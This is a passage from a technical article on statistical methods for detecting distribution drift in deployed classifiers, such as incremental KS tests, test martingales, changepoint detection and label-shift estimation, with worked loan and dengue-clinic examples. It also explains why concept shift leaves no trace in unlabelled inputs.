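
Each new case changes only one or two values, so sorting two windows of 1,000 values again every time is wasteful. In *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, dos Reis, Flach and colleagues (2016) avoid this by storing the running count used to calculate D and updating it.

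The count is the height of the walk from the worked example, where the order R R R C R C R C C C gave heights of 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Suppose the current window slides, losing the income of 3.5 and gaining one of 8.5. Removing 3.5, the first C, takes away a downward step, so every later height goes up by 1. Adding 8.5 puts a new downward step at the end. The order is now R R R R C R C C C C, the greatest height is 4, and D rises from 3/5 to 4/5.

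Adding 1 to every later height one value at a time would still be slow, so the method keeps the sorted values in a *treap*, a binary search tree that uses random priorities to stay balanced. Each node also stores the highest and lowest count in the part of the tree below it. To raise a whole block of values, the program records the change at the block's top node and applies it to the nodes below only when it later visits them. Inserting or removing a value takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of stored values, and the program reads D directly from the top of the tree. With windows of 1,000 cases, dos Reis and colleagues processed a stream of 10,000 values in 0.04 seconds, against 5.3 seconds for the standard test. The open-source library Frouros implements the method as *IncrementalKSTest*.

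The basic version assumes that the two windows keep a fixed ratio of sizes, which sliding windows do. Ties are a bigger problem because the published pseudocode gives each tied value its own place in the order, so the stored maximum can exceed the true D. If each window held a single income and the two were equal, it would return D = 1 instead of 0. Round incomes, which often tie, therefore need separate treatment, or the test will raise too many alarms.

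To detect drift without labels, dos Reis and colleagues keep one such tree for each feature. The reference holds the classifier's training values, and the current window holds the last 100 or 500 cases. After each prediction they run the KS test on every feature at α = 0.001, and any rejection counts as drift. They request labels for the current window only after detecting drift, and then retrain the classifier on those cases.

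They also ran the test on a naive Bayes classifier's output probabilities, once with a fixed reference and once with two adjacent sliding windows. Averaged over six datasets, the fixed reference reached about 91% of the accuracy of a constantly retrained classifier and used 26% of the labels. The sliding windows reached 82% with 16% of the labels. The difference was clearest on a dataset of five people typing the same password, who probably sped up with practice. The sliding windows never raised an alarm there, and accuracy was 48%, compared with 72% for the fixed reference.

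### Betting against stability

A test repeated at a constant α on independent batches is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A *test martingale* keeps the total chance of a false alarm below α, even if the data are checked after every case, forever.

The idea is to bet against the null hypothesis with imaginary money. The account starts at 1. In each round the bettor places a bet that is fair if nothing has changed, meaning that the expected balance after the round equals the balance before it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true and the balance can't go below zero,

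P(the balance ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. A fair game can't raise the expected balance above 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The bank can therefore raise an alarm when the balance reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the bound as quite tight in practice. In work that began in 2005, Ho applied a related inequality for martingales to data streams (*On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream*, 2012).

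Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, turned this into a two-sample test. In each round the bettor sees one new reference case r and one new current case c, and the balance changes by a factor of

1 + λ · (g(c) − g(r))

where g is a function with values between −1/2 and 1/2, and λ is the stake, between −1 and 1. If r and c come from the same distribution, g(c) − g(r) is zero on average, so the bet is fair whatever g and λ are. The bettor may choose them using earlier rounds, but not the current one.

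For the bank, let g be 1/2 for a low income and −1/2 for a high one, and let λ be 0.5. The balance grows by half when only the current applicant has a low income, and halves when only the reference applicant does. If 20% of both groups have low incomes, each outcome happens in 16% of rounds, and the average factor is 1. In the first section's covariate shift, the low-income share of current applicants rises to 65%, so the bettor wins in 52% of rounds and loses in 7%. The balance then typically grows by about 18% a round and reaches 20 after about 19 pairs of applicants.

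Under the label shift, the share rises only to 21.3%. Even with the best possible stake, about 4% of the balance, the bettor needs around 11,000 pairs. That is fewer than the 14,600 applicants per window that the fixed-size test needed for 80% power, but this bettor has the advantage of knowing which feature to bet on and in which direction. The main gain is that the bank doesn't have to guess the size of the change in advance, because a large change ends the test early and a small one takes longer.

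In practice, the bettor has to learn g and λ as the data arrive. Shekhar and Ramdas start the stake λ at zero and adjust it after every round according to past wins and losses. For g they use an estimate of the function that best separates the two samples so far, such as the function behind MMD. In a KS version, g is a step function that jumps at some income, and the bettor divides the money between the two directions. If the distributions differ, the tests they analyze eventually raise an alarm with probability 1. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the distributions, so detecting a distance half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

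The guarantee requires a fresh reference case for every round. If the bank reuses old ones, the bettor already knows what r will be, and the bet is no longer fair. Storing the 12,000 applicants from the year the model was built would be enough for 12,000 rounds. The kernel version also slows down with every round, because it has to compare each new case with all the earlier ones.

### The average time to a false alarm

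A balance that shrinks during a long quiet period is slow to recover. If it has fallen to 0.01, it must grow 2,000-fold to trigger the alarm, even if a large change has just happened. Methods for detecting a change at an unknown moment therefore drop the lifetime guarantee. They will eventually raise a false alarm, but they control the average time until one, called the average run length.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) describes two classical methods of this kind. Both use the likelihood ratio L, the probability of the new case after the change divided by its probability before the change. CUSUM raises the balance to 1 if it has fallen below 1, then multiplies it by L. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds 1 to the balance before each multiplication. If nothing has changed, L averages 1, so the expected Shiryaev–Roberts balance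 after t cases is t. With an alarm threshold of 12,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 12,000 cases on average. For a bank with 1,000 applicants a month, that is at most about one false alarm a year.

The target is then the shortest average delay after a real change, for a given average time to a false alarm. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are optimal or nearly so when L is known, which it rarely is. Evans and G'Sell observed that under label shift a classifier's score is enough to calculate it. Suppose the bank watches for its default rate doubling from 3.6% to 7.2%. For an applicant whose predicted default probability is s,

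L = 0.963 + 1.037 · s

An applicant's score of 10% multiplies the balance by 1.066, and a score of 2% multiplies it by 0.983. The formula needs no labels, but it is valid only if the scores are accurate probabilities and the change is a label shift. If the new default rate is unknown, the method averages over a range of possible rates. Evans and G'Sell tested the method on patient data about dengue, a viral disease with sudden outbreaks.

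### Why correlated cases break the error rates

Like a single KS test, all of these methods assume that cases are independent. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) points out that data can depend on their own past even if the process that generates them never changes, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* notes that many real-world streams show this dependence.

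Suppose a sensor's readings have a correlation of φ between one reading and the next, φ² between readings two steps apart, and so on. In a long window, the variance of the average is larger than for independent readings by a factor of

(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so 3,000 readings contain as much information about the average as 1,000 independent ones. A standard test that compares two averages at α = 0.05 then gives a false alarm 26% of the time, rising to 65% with φ = 0.9. The KS test's false-alarm rate is above 30% at φ = 0.5. Shuffling the readings does not help, because it breaks up the runs of similar readings and makes the real order look unusual.

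Overlapping windows make the first false alarm come later than the nominal rate suggests, and correlation between cases makes it come sooner. When a monitor has both, its false-alarm rate is unknown until someone measures it.

The simplest correction is to estimate the inflated variance, called the long-run variance, and raise the threshold to match. Another is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and test the prediction errors, which are closer to independent. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tried both. Without a correction, its detector could end up raising alarms constantly. The variance correction worked when the correlation was mild and the change not too small. The paper recommends testing the prediction errors when the correlation is strong.

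Real data are harder because slow fluctuations and drift look alike. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set the thresholds of several label-based detectors to give 5% false alarms on shuffled data. On two streams in their original order, the rate was 68% to 99%. In one version, correcting for the dependence removed nearly all the false alarms and nearly all the power. The paper attributes the remaining alarms to real drift in the data, separate from the artificial change that the detectors were meant to find.

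One dataset from dos Reis and colleagues probably has the same difficulty. It records hourly bicycle rentals with the weather and the season, and a window of 100 cases covers about four days. With model replacement, the alarms came so often that the nearest-neighbor classifier used 98% of the labels. Four days of similar weather can look different from four days in another month, and whether that counts as drift depends on the period the bank or the bicycle company wants to treat as normal.

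*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) proves that a stream with drift also shows dependence over time, so drift and dependence can't be fully separated by their symptoms. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, argue that stationarity, the usual notion of stability for time series, is not a suitable definition of "no drift" for dependent data.

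Tests based on betting can also raise false alarms when readings are related over time. If today's reading predicts tomorrow's, a bettor can profit from the prediction, and the balance grows even though the long-run distribution is the same. Shekhar and Ramdas allow the distributions to change over time, provided that the two streams change together. The bank could use their test to compare applicants at two branches on the same day, since a holiday or a pay day affects both. A stored reference does not change along with this month's data, so for that comparison the bank has to estimate its false-alarm rate from long stretches of past data, kept in their original order.

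## Which changes leave no trace in unlabelled data?

Every test described so far uses the inputs or numbers calculated from them. If the distribution of the inputs has not changed, the test raises alarms at exactly its false-alarm rate, however badly the model is performing. No choice of statistic, kernel or window can overcome this limit.

### The most that any test can achieve

Suppose a test uses N current inputs. Let P_old be their joint distribution if nothing has changed, and P_new their joint distribution after some change. The *total variation distance* (TV) between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no data could come from both. For a single income, the true KS gap is the same idea limited to events of the form "the income is at most x", so the gap can never exceed TV. For any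 test with false-alarm rate at most α,

power ≤ α + TV(P_old, P_new)

To prove this, we first fix the reference window and any random numbers the test uses, such as the shuffles in a permutation test. The result then depends only on the N current inputs, so the test raises an alarm exactly when they fall in some set R. The probability of an alarm is P_new(R) after the change and P_old(R) without it, and by the definition of TV these differ by at most TV. Averaged over all reference windows and random numbers, P_new(R) becomes the power and P_old(R) becomes the false-alarm rate, so these also differ by at most TV.

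The argument holds even if the cases are not independent. It also covers a monitor that runs every day, if N is the number of inputs in a year and R contains every year with at least one alarm.

Under pure concept shift with independent cases, P(X) stays the same, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0 for every N. A test's power on unlabelled data therefore equals its false-alarm rate, however many applicants the bank has.

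The same proof covers a monitor of the model's scores, because the samples whose scores trigger an alarm still form a set R of inputs. It also covers monitors of embeddings, of the model's confidence and of the disagreement between two fixed models. Two fixed models disagree about the same applicants whether or not those applicants repay, although Solozobov lists disagreement between models as a signal that can expose concept drift. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) built a detector for the telecommunications company Ericsson that compares the deployed model with a second "inspector" model. They note that it cannot detect concept drift until the inspector has been retrained during deployment, which uses some new labels.

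The bound is also informative when P(X) changes only slightly, as under label shift, where a change in P(Y|X) leaves a trace in the inputs. In the loan example, the default rate doubled but the low-income share rose only from 20% to 21.3%. For 1,000 current applicants, TV is about 0.40, so no test at α = 0.05 can have power above 45%, even with an unlimited reference window. The best possible test, given the exact old share and the direction of the change, has power of about 27%, compared with about 11% for the ordinary comparison of two windows of 1,000.

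### A reversal without an alarm and an alarm without harm

Let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if X is above one half, and with probability 0.1 if it is below. The model predicts 1 above one half and 0 below. This is the best possible rule, and it is right 90% of the time.

If the relation reverses, so that the label is 1 with probability 0.1 above one half and 0.9 below, the model is right only 10% of the time, but every input test behaves as before. The share of labels equal to 1 is still 50%, so the bank could not detect the reversal from the total number of 1s alone.

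If instead the original relation holds and X becomes uniform between 0.2 and 1, the two cumulative curves are farthest apart at 0.2, where the old one is 0.2 and the new one is 0. The true gap of 0.2 equals the KS test's critical value for about 92 cases per window.

| | True gap in X | Chance of a KS alarm, 1,000 cases per window | Cases the model predicts as 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
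| Original | 0 | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Relation reversed | 0 | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| X between 0.2 and 1 | 0.2 | practically 100% | 62.5% | 90% |

The alarm in the last row is correct because the inputs have changed. The model is right 90% of the time at every value of X, so its accuracy stays at 90% whatever the mix of inputs. In general, covariate shift changes accuracy only by moving cases towards regions where the model does better or worse than average.

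For some types of model, covariate shift can also change which model is best. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) proves that for decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers, a change in P(X) alone never prevents a single model from doing well both before and after. It can for linear regression, because a straight line that fits a curve well in one region may fit it badly in another.

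### The same unlabelled data fit many accuracies

A direct estimate of the model's accuracy would be more informative than the yes-or-no answer of a statistical test. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) examined the case of unlimited data, where the old joint distribution P(X,Y) and the new P(X) are known perfectly. Their Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions about the classifier, the new accuracy can be identified if and only if these distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, determine the new P(Y|X) uniquely.

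One direction is easy, because anyone who knows the new P(X) and the new P(Y|X) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose that two candidates for the new P(Y|X) both fit everything that is known. Choose a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first candidate gives label 1 the higher probability, and 1 wherever it gives the lower. This classifier makes more errors under the first candidate than under the second. The difference between its two error rates is the average, over the new inputs, of

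|P₁(Y=1|x) − P₂(Y=1|x)|

In the reversal example, the two candidates differ by 0.8 at every x, so the error rates are 90% and 10%. Both candidates fit the known facts, so no calculation from those facts can show which error rate is correct.

The proof uses a classifier picked to suit the argument, so it rules out only a method that works for every classifier. A particular model may still have the same accuracy under all the candidates. Without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every type of shift (Corollary 1).

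The bank's estimate of the new default rate depends heavily on which kind of shift it assumes. Suppose it knows the old default rates for both income groups exactly and sees the low-income share rise to 21.3%. The overall default rate is now 3.7% if the change is a covariate shift and 7.2% if it is a label shift. These are also the error rates of a rule that predicts repayment for every applicant. Without either assumption, any default rate from 0% to 100% fits the data.

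Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which the inputs of each class follow a normal curve and the proportions of the two classes change. They state that every classifier has a different error under covariate shift than under label shift. This is slightly too strong, because the last step of their calculation has a sign error. The two errors are equal if the classes were equally common at first and the classifier's cut-off is halfway between the curves. Any other cut-off gives different errors, so the corollary still holds.

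*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) addresses the related problem of training a model for new data when all the labels are old. It considers three assumptions that might make this possible: the old and new inputs have similar distributions, some available classifier has a low error on both, and P(Y|X) stays the same (covariate shift). It shows that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough, whatever the learning algorithm.

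This result is compatible with that of Garg and colleagues, who show that assuming covariate shift is enough to identify the new accuracy if the new inputs all lie within the range of the old ones. The results differ because Garg and colleagues start from perfect knowledge of the old distribution, while Ben David and colleagues give the learner a finite sample, which may contain no old case that resembles the new ones.

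They also examined reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to old labeled cases that resemble the new inputs. They constructed pairs of problems with indistinguishable training data in which reweighting greatly helps in one and does serious damage in the other. A bank that reweights its old loans after a drift alarm therefore can't tell from the training data alone whether reweighting will help or do harm.

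### How the relation changes while the inputs stay the same

A common cause is a change in something the bank does not record. If U is the unrecorded variable, the relation that the model learns is an average over its values:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) · P(u|X)

Suppose 5% of low-income applicants with secure jobs default, and 25% of those with insecure jobs do. If a quarter of low-income applicants have insecure jobs, their overall default rate is 10%. If an economic downturn raises that share to three quarters, the rate rises to 20%, as in the concept-shift row of the loan table, even though the effect of income and job security on default has not changed. A bank that recorded job security would see this as a covariate shift, and a chi-squared test would detect it easily. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends partly on which features the bank collects.

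The definition of the label can also change. If the bank starts counting a loan as in default after 60 days instead of 90, more loans get the label 1 even though the applicants are the same. When a website bans a new category of posts, the correct label for those posts changes immediately, while people keep writing them as before.

People also change their behavior, sometimes in response to the model, as the subprime mortgage lenders studied by Rajan, Seru and Vig did. Fraudsters can copy the amounts and times of honest customers' purchases. A fraud model then misses the fraud, because similar transactions in its training data were nearly always honest.

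In the fraud example the inputs do change, but too little to notice. If 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and that share stays the same, a new method adopted by every fraudster produces a true KS gap of at most 0.001. The critical value falls to 0.001 only when each window contains about 3.7 million transactions. Changes in rare classes are hard to see in the inputs even when they badly harm the model.

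A better test can catch some changes that another test misses, such as a change in correlations that escapes per-feature tests. But changes that leave no trace in unlabelled data can be detected only with new information, such as labels. Customer complaints and human reviewers' decisions can also help if they depend on facts that the model's inputs leave out.

### How often does P(Y|X) change?

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), measured how much of the loss in accuracy on real tabular data comes from changes in P(Y|X). They used five datasets from the US census and traffic records, training models on one place or period and testing them on another. To separate the effects of P(Y|X) and P(X), they used a method that reweights the training and test cases to the same mix of inputs, mostly inputs common in both. If the model still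 does worse on the test data, P(Y|X) must have changed, and the rest of the loss comes from the change in P(X).

The table gives examples for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Prediction task | Trained on → tested on | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
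| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, artificial shift | mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues then examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of them, more than half of the loss came from P(Y|X), although the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. They suspect missing features are the reason. For example, the census data do not describe the local economy, so the same education and occupation go with a different income in Puerto Rico. The difference was largest for college graduates in fields such as management, business and education.

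The figures do not carry over directly to drift, because almost all the pairs compare places, whereas a monitor compares periods. The one change over time in the table was mostly a change in P(X), and Liu and colleagues found that P(X) played a prominent role only in the data that span several years. The 169 pairs also leave out every change that did little harm, so they do not measure how often P(Y|X) stays stable. When the team looked at five popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups, a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group.

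Later work on tabular data has also been limited to comparisons between places. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a November 2024 revision of the study, covers 60,000 combinations of methods and settings and again finds that changes in P(Y|X) are the most common type. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 pairs of places from three census datasets. It assumes that such changes are common and studies how to adapt to them, so its many pairs do not provide a separate estimate of their frequency.

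In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern for data that arrive over time. They cut five real data streams into batches and trained a random forest on each batch to learn its P(Y|X). Labelling one batch's inputs with another batch's forest let them change P(X) and P(Y|X) separately. They trained five types of model on 400 cases each and tested them on 200 cases with no drift, with a change in P(X) only, and with a change in P(Y|X) only, repeating this 500 times for each stream.

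On synthetic streams, changes in P(Y|X) lowered performance far more than changes in P(X), as the literature had long assumed. On the real streams, both types of drift had much weaker effects. Changes in P(X) were slightly more likely to lower performance for every type of model except the support vector machine, even though the team had artificially strengthened the changes in P(Y|X) in some streams. In two of the five, credit-card transactions and web traffic, the natural change in P(Y|X) was too weak to use.

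These results probably understate the damage from changes in P(Y|X). A random forest smooths over details that it cannot learn from one batch, so the simulated labels may have lost part of the real change. Models trained on only 400 cases also have large gaps in what they have learned, which makes them more vulnerable to new inputs than a bank's model trained on a million loans. Together, the two studies suggest that P(Y|X) is likely to be different when a model is moved to a new place, and may or may not change when the model stays where it is. A bank cannot use unlabelled data to determine whether P(Y|X) has changed.

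### Testing label-free detectors on these changes

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) searched for detectors that never need labels. They found 61 publications on unsupervised drift detection and excluded 21 because the method needed labels at some stage. Only ten met all their conditions, and they ran seven of these on eleven real data streams. They recommend three of the seven, depending on the measure of success.

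The benchmark does not test the detectors on pure concept shift, because Lukats and colleagues accept that detectors using only the features cannot notice it. The times of the changes are known for only one of the eleven streams. On the other ten, they judged each detector by how well a classifier running alongside it performed, and one of their performance measures tends to favor detectors that raise alarms more often. A good result on those streams shows that the alarms helped the classifier, but not which changes the detector missed.

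In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced one of four types of change at a random but known point. One type, label swap, exchanges the labels of classes and leaves the features unchanged, much like the reversal example. They compared 14 detectors, most of which track a model's errors and therefore need labels. SEED, STEPD and ABCD performed best overall.

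Cerqueira and colleagues cite ABCD as a method that monitors features. ABCD's good overall ranking does not contradict the power bound, because the other three types of change generally alter the inputs. On label swaps alone, any detector that receives only features must raise alarms at its false-alarm rate. If a label-free detector appears to do better than that in such a benchmark, the cause is either chance or a leak of label information into the features.

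Solozobov's loan experiment, in which an artificial change confined to P(Y|X) moved none of four label-free monitors, passes this check. It also included two scenarios with identical changes to the features, one of which changed the labels as well, so the monitors had to give the same readings for both. The feature changes were large, raising the features' PSI by up to 1.84, which shows that the monitors were working. But an operator could not have told from them whether only the population had changed or the model had also become worse at predicting who defaults. The result of exactly zero under pure concept shift follows from the monitors' definitions, so it is better read as a check on the software than as a finding about credit.

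The term "concept-drift detector" can obscure this limit. Pham and colleagues point out that many methods described this way monitor only P(X), assuming that P(X) and P(Y|X) usually change together. That assumption may often be reasonable, but it isn't guaranteed, and the absence of an alarm is no evidence that it holds.

### When a monitor has labels but follows one score

The power bound holds for any kind of data, as long as P_old and P_new are the distributions of the data the monitor tests. A monitor that has labels can therefore also miss a change if it reduces each case to one number and the distribution of that number stays the same.

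Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, gives an example from *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a model's predictions into sets or intervals that contain the true label with a chosen probability. For each labeled case, the method scores how typical the label is given the input, and ranks this score among those of earlier cases. The rank, as a fraction, is the case's p-value. If the data have not changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor uses a test martingale to test for departures from this even spread.

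In the example, X and Y start as normal variables with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The score is the probability density of Y given X, which depends only on how far Y lies from its forecast, X/2. The means move after the first 10,000 of 20,000 cases. When both means move to 2, the average forecast is 1 but the average Y is 2, so the labels look less typical and the balance grows beyond 10²⁵⁵. When the mean of X moves to 20 and that of Y to 10, the average forecast is 10, which matches the new mean of Y. The p-values stay evenly spread and the balance shrinks, although the old and new cases form two separate clouds. The same happens whenever the mean of Y changes by half as much as the mean of X.

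The change in this example is harmless, although the term "conformal blindness" sounds alarming. The relation between X and Y has not changed, so this is a covariate shift, and the prediction intervals remain valid and equally narrow. Hallberg Szabadváry acknowledges this, describing the forecaster's beliefs as wrong only in ways that do not matter for her predictions. A KS test on X would detect the change from a handful of cases, whereas the labelled monitor misses it, which is the opposite of the reversal example.

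In a more serious variation, X and the distance between Y and its forecast, X/2, keep the same distributions, but Y always lies above the forecast when X is positive and below it when X is negative. P(Y|X) has changed but P(X) has not, so tests on the inputs can't detect the change. The score depends only on the distance, so its p-values stay evenly spread. The old model's mean squared error is still 0.75, but a retrained model could reduce it to about 0.27. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues showed in 2022 that, more generally, a fixed model's loss can stay the same while the best model changes, and that the loss can change while the best model stays the same.

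Averages over groups can also hide a change. If the bank's model makes errors on 10% of all applicants, and its error rate rises to 16% for the fifth of applicants with low incomes and falls to 8.5% for the rest, the overall rate is still 10%.

Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores, such as adding one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the old average relative to the spread of the data. That detects the move to (20, 10) but not the variation above, because the Mahalanobis distance also depends only on X and the size of the forecast error. Running several monitors requires a correction for multiple tests. The note leaves open which scores, in general, miss changes in this way. It also warns that an attacker who knows the score and the old distribution might design a change that the score does not detect.

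A monitor that compares forecast errors with inputs can easily detect the variation. Before the change, the error Y − X/2 has the same sign as X half the time, and afterwards it always does. If nothing had changed, the signs would match in ten labeled cases in a row about one time in a thousand.

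## When can unlabelled data show that a model has become less accurate?

The same unlabelled data can be consistent with many different accuracies, so to estimate accuracy a bank must make an assumption about how the new labels relate to the new inputs. It can assume covariate shift, label shift, or a stable relation between the model's confidence and its correctness. Each assumption leads to a method for estimating the new error rate, which a two-sample test does not provide. If the assumption is wrong, the method usually still returns a plausible estimate.

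### One set of inputs, two error rates

Suppose a clinic diagnoses dengue from a single test reading. The readings of patients without dengue (class 0) follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of patients with dengue (class 1) follow N(2,1). When the clinic built its model, 20% of patients had dengue. The rule with the fewest errors then diagnoses dengue whenever the reading is above

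1 + ½ · ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.69

This rule wrongly diagnoses dengue in 4.5% of the patients who don't have it and misses 37.9% of those who do, so its error rate is 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 37.9% = 11.2%.

An outbreak then doubles the share of dengue patients to 40%, which is a label shift. The old and new cumulative curves are farthest apart at a reading of 1, where the gap is 0.2 × (2Φ(1) − 1) ≈ 0.14. That equals the KS test's critical value at about 200 patients per window, so the test will soon raise an alarm. The rule's error rate is now 0.6 × 4.5% + 0.4 × 37.9% = 17.9%.

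The same readings could also occur without an outbreak. Nearby doctors might start referring more patients with high readings, while the chance of dengue at any given reading stays the same, which is a covariate shift. If these referrals produced the same mix of readings as the outbreak, about 30% of patients would have dengue and the rule's error rate would be 13.8%.

| | Patients with dengue | Error of the old rule | Error of the best rule |
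|---|---|---|---|
| Original year | 20% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Outbreak (label shift) | 40% | 17.9% | 15.4% |
| Referrals (covariate shift) | 30% | 13.8% | 13.8% |

The clinic should lower its cut-off to 1.20 in the outbreak, but the old cut-off is still the best one for the referrals. The distribution of readings is identical in both cases, so the clinic can't tell which case it is in from the readings alone, however many it collects.

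The clinic is a numerical version of Garg and colleagues' example with two normal curves. Both error rates come from the model's old errors, weighted differently. Under label shift, the weight depends on the class, so missed dengue patients count 0.4/0.2 = 2 times and wrong diagnoses of dengue count 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. Under covariate shift, the weight depends only on the reading. A missed dengue patient with a reading of 1 counts once, because readings near 1 are as common as before.

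The inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, an outbreak changes the proportions of the two classes but not the distribution of readings within each class, so a cluster of readings around 8 would need another explanation. Covariate shift is compatible with any distribution of readings. When the readings fit both assumptions, the clinic needs outside knowledge to choose between them, such as news of an outbreak or a new referral policy.

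### Covariate shift: reweighting old errors

If P(Y|X) has stayed the same, the model is as accurate as before on each kind of input, and only the mix of inputs has changed. *Importance weighting* corrects for the mix. It takes old labeled cases and computes

new error = average of w(x) · (1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right)

where w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x) is the ratio of the new input density to the old one.

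In the loan example, covariate shift raised the low-income share of applicants from 20% to 65%. Each old low-income loan gets a weight of 65/20 = 3.25 and each high-income loan a weight of 35/80 = 0.44. The reweighted default rate is 7.2%, which is correct.

Reweighting can also show that the drift behind an alarm is harmless. When X shifts to the range 0.2 to 1 in the reversal example, the KS test raises an alarm but the reweighted error rate stays at 10%.

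Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. Under a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 old loans weighted as above carry about as much information as 440 unweighted ones. With many features, the bank also has to estimate the weights, which it can do with a domain classifier. If the two windows have the same size and the classifier gives a case a probability c of being new, the weight is c/(1 − c). A few cases may get very large weights, so practitioners often cap them, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate.

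Reweighting fails without warning if P(Y|X) has changed. In the reversal example, the inputs stayed the same, so every weight is 1 and the estimated error rate is still 10% when the true one is 90%. Reweighting also fails if the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, since the bank then has no similar old cases to reweight.

### Label shift: recovering the new class shares

If P(X|Y) has stayed the same, the model still recognizes each class as often as before. The clinic knows from old labeled data that its rule diagnoses dengue in 62.1% of the patients who have it (the true positive rate, TPR) and 4.5% of those who don't (the false positive rate, FPR). If q is the new share of patients with dengue, the share r of patients that the rule diagnoses must be

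r = q · TPR + (1 − q) · FPR

The clinic can count r without labels and solve for q:

q = (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the outbreak, the share of diagnosed patients rises from 16.0% to 27.5%, so q = (27.5 − 4.5)/(62.1 − 4.5) = 0.40. The new error rate is therefore 0.4 × 37.9% + 0.6 × 4.5% = 17.9%.

With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. The coefficients form the model's *confusion matrix*, which records how often the model predicts each class for cases from each true class. A unique solution exists only if the matrix is invertible. For two classes, this means TPR and FPR must differ. A rule that diagnoses dengue equally often in patients with and without it gives no information about q.

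The matrix may also be invertible but so close to singular that the estimates are too noisy to be useful. With 200 new patients, the clinic's estimate of q has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 17.9% plus or minus 3.6 points. If the rule had a TPR of only 30% and an FPR of 25%, the standard error of q would be 28 points even with 1,000 patients.

Garg and colleagues describe an alternative that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. The estimated class shares are those that make the new inputs most likely. With unlimited data the estimate is correct, provided that no class's input distribution is a weighted sum of the others. The likelihood is built from the ratio L that Evans and G'Sell used to detect label shift. L is also the weight w(x) that an input would get under label shift.

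These methods estimate how much the change matters and let the clinic correct its cut-off, but they fail if P(X|Y) changes. If the readings rose because of referrals, the clinic would still calculate a dengue share of 40% and an error rate of 17.9%, when the true figures are 30% and 13.8%. An estimate of q below 0 or above 1 would reveal that the assumption of an unchanged P(X|Y) is wrong, but an estimate of 40% would not.

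### Using the model's own confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for its chosen class, called its confidence. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right at every level, so that cases with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Its average confidence on new cases then estimates its accuracy, but a model calibrated on old data may not be calibrated on new data. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) explains why these estimates tend to be too optimistic. Estimating the error rate from average confidence amounts to assuming that the true class shares equal the predicted ones, and no other class shares would give a lower error rate. In the outbreak, the model diagnoses dengue in 27.5% of patients when 40% have it, so at least 12.5% of its predictions must be wrong, whatever its confidence.

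One method estimates a model's error from the smallest total change that would make its predictions on the new data match the class shares of the old data. This estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence, and it was up to three times more accurate on image and text benchmarks. The method assumes that the class shares have hardly changed, which is false in a disease outbreak.

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not require calibration. It has three steps:

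1. Give each old labeled case a score, such as the model's confidence.
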